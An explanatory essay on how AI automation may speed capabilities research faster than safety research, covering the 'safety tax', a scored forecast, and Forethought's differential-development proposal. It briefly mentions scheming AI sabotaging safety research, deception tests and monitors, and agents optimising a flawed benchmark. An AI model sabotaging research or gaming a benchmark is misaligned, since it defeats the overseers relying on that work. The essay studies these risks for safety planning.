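When AI speeds up one part of a job, the slower parts limit how fast the whole job can go. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If one day of a ten-day project needs human judgement, AI can make the project at most ten times faster, and if two and a half days need it, at most four times faster. The same tool can therefore speed up two fields by very different amounts.

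Owen Cotton-Barratt has explored how using AI for research could change the *safety tax*, a concept related to the alignment tax. The safety tax is the amount people must invest in safety to stay safe at a given level of technology. Unlike better solar panels, AI may help people do research and negotiate treaties. The necessary tax rises if companies automate capabilities research first and falls if they automate safety research first. AI that helped companies and governments coordinate could also make a high tax easier to meet.

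A hypothetical company has 100 capabilities researchers and 20 safety researchers. Without AI, each does one unit of work a year, and every five units of capabilities work create a need for one unit of safety work.

| | Capability work done | Safety work needed | Safety work done | Safety staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Capabilities research 10 times faster, safety research 4 times | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 50 |
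| Safety research 10 times faster, capabilities research 4 times | 400 | 80 | 200 | 8 |

When capabilities research speeds up more than safety research, the safety team does four times as much work as before but still falls 120 units short. The company would have to more than double the team to keep up. A report that safety research had become four times faster would be accurate but would leave out this shortfall.

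The need for safety work per unit of capability may also change. Cotton-Barratt thinks, without much confidence, that it will peak when AI is mildly to moderately superhuman. Systems about as able as people have few ways to threaten humanity, and by the time much stronger systems exist, researchers will probably have worked out most of the theory of supervising them. In the period between, AI may have automated some research fields far more than others. This could favour safety research, but he suspects it will favour capability research, because good measures of capability are easier to design than good measures of safety, and safety work may need philosophical judgement.

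### Which research speeds up first

A forum post, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, predicts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does. Its author scored five areas of each kind from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that AI should speed up more easily. Averaging the scores within each group shows where the difference comes from:

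| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on capabilities' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Data for training AI on the work | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Shortage of labour more than of computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
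| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Overall | | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

Clear feedback contributes most to capabilities research's lead over safety research. Without it, the lead would shrink to less than 0.1, because safety research gains almost as much from needing less computing power. The search for better pretraining methods is the exception among the capabilities areas. It depends so heavily on computing power that three safety areas score higher.

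The author spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. The scores mix personal judgement with ratings from three chatbots, and the result is sensitive to the weights. The model also doesn't account for researchers moving between fields, and a broad advance in AI might speed up every area at almost the same time. The size of the overall effect is uncertain too, because experts disagree about whether automation could dramatically accelerate AI progress, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

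One commenter expected feedback on capabilities to get worse, because once a model can do week-long tasks, testing whether its successor is better also takes a long time, while many safety tests can stay short. The commenter made an exception for pretraining and efficiency, which have good quick measures. Chen and colleagues have the opposite worry, that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because serious failures may appear only after days of autonomous work. Both could be right, because long tests slow any research that depends on them.

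The forecast's author recommends turning more safety problems into ones with a score, as Anthropic's study did. That would give agents something to improve, but a poor benchmark would also let them make rapid progress on the wrong thing. For example, if a sycophancy test mostly measured reading comprehension, an automated safety researcher trying to improve scores on it would be doing capabilities research, even though its instructions hadn't changed.

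### Choosing which abilities to build

*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a work in progress from the research group Forethought, proposes dealing with the problem earlier by influencing which abilities AI systems have. Forethought is most worried about the ability to do AI research, because fully automating that research could make progress extremely fast and leave people little time to respond.

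Under the proposal, an international project would have a monopoly on training very large models meant to automate machine-learning research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could still train large models for other purposes. Governments would use grants, prizes and promises to buy the results to encourage abilities that help society cope, such as forecasting, policy analysis and finding mutually beneficial agreements. Forethought thinks that companies would accept this more readily than a ban on all leading models, and that other countries would have less reason to race.

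Forethought identifies two risks with rules restricting AI that does AI research. The rules might miss a dangerous ability, or someone might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden things. A reader doubted that anyone could clearly define this kind of AI. Forethought replied that fraud laws work without precisely defining every fraud, and that only a handful of companies could afford models of the relevant size.

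Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are hard to fit into this scheme because they search the literature, design training methods and run experiments, which is machine-learning research. A strict version of the rule would confine strong systems of this kind to the international project, so safety researchers elsewhere would lose access to them too. That loss might be justified if capabilities research benefits first, as forecast.

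### Judging the tool or its use

Sceptics can argue that any tool for automating research will mainly speed up capabilities research, which has more people, more money and clearer feedback. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers could spend the time they save on advancing capabilities. The tenfold forecast concedes a significant risk that tools for automating safety research will also speed up capabilities research. Anthropic has released its system for anyone to use, and a user could replace the deception benchmarks with maths problems.

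The best reply is that companies are automating capabilities research anyway, so a safety team's tool may do little to speed it up. Christiano made the same counterfactual argument about RLHF. The argument is stronger for a company with its own agents than for a small laboratory that could not have built them. The monitors and deception tests in Anthropic's system also have less commercial use than the search procedure around them.

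The formula for differential progress doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a tool provides 100 weeks of research. A week on safety adds 2 points of safety and no capability, while a week on capabilities adds 3 points of capability and only the safety that the default trend predicts. These numbers are invented, except that the last row borrows Anthropic's 12%:

| Weeks on safety | Weeks on capabilities | Differential progress | Capability gained |
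|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 120 | 120 |
| 12 | 88 | 24 | 264 |

Differential progress is positive in every row because the subtraction scores capabilities work as zero, never as negative. The answers change if hastening capability also counts as a harm, as Christiano suggested. With 60 weeks on safety, the tool does more good than harm if each point of capability offsets less than 1 point of safety. With 12 weeks, the same tool does so only if each point of capability offsets less than about 0.09 points of safety.

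A tool can still speed up one kind of research more than the other, for example by making safety researchers four times faster and capabilities researchers twice as fast. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track this difference by comparing AI's performance on safety and capabilities research tasks, and by asking whether safety teams gain as much as pretraining teams. But current tests mostly cover software engineering, which both kinds of research need, and METR's criticism of staff surveys also applies here.

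The criterion works better for decisions about access. The forecast includes suggestions that a company could use each new model only for safety research for its first month, or commit a fixed share of its computing power to automated safety research. Either policy can be compared with what the company would otherwise have done with the same agents, and an auditor could check from the company's computing records whether it kept its word. Nobody can make that comparison or do that audit for a tool that anyone can download, so its makers have to judge it by who is likely to use it.
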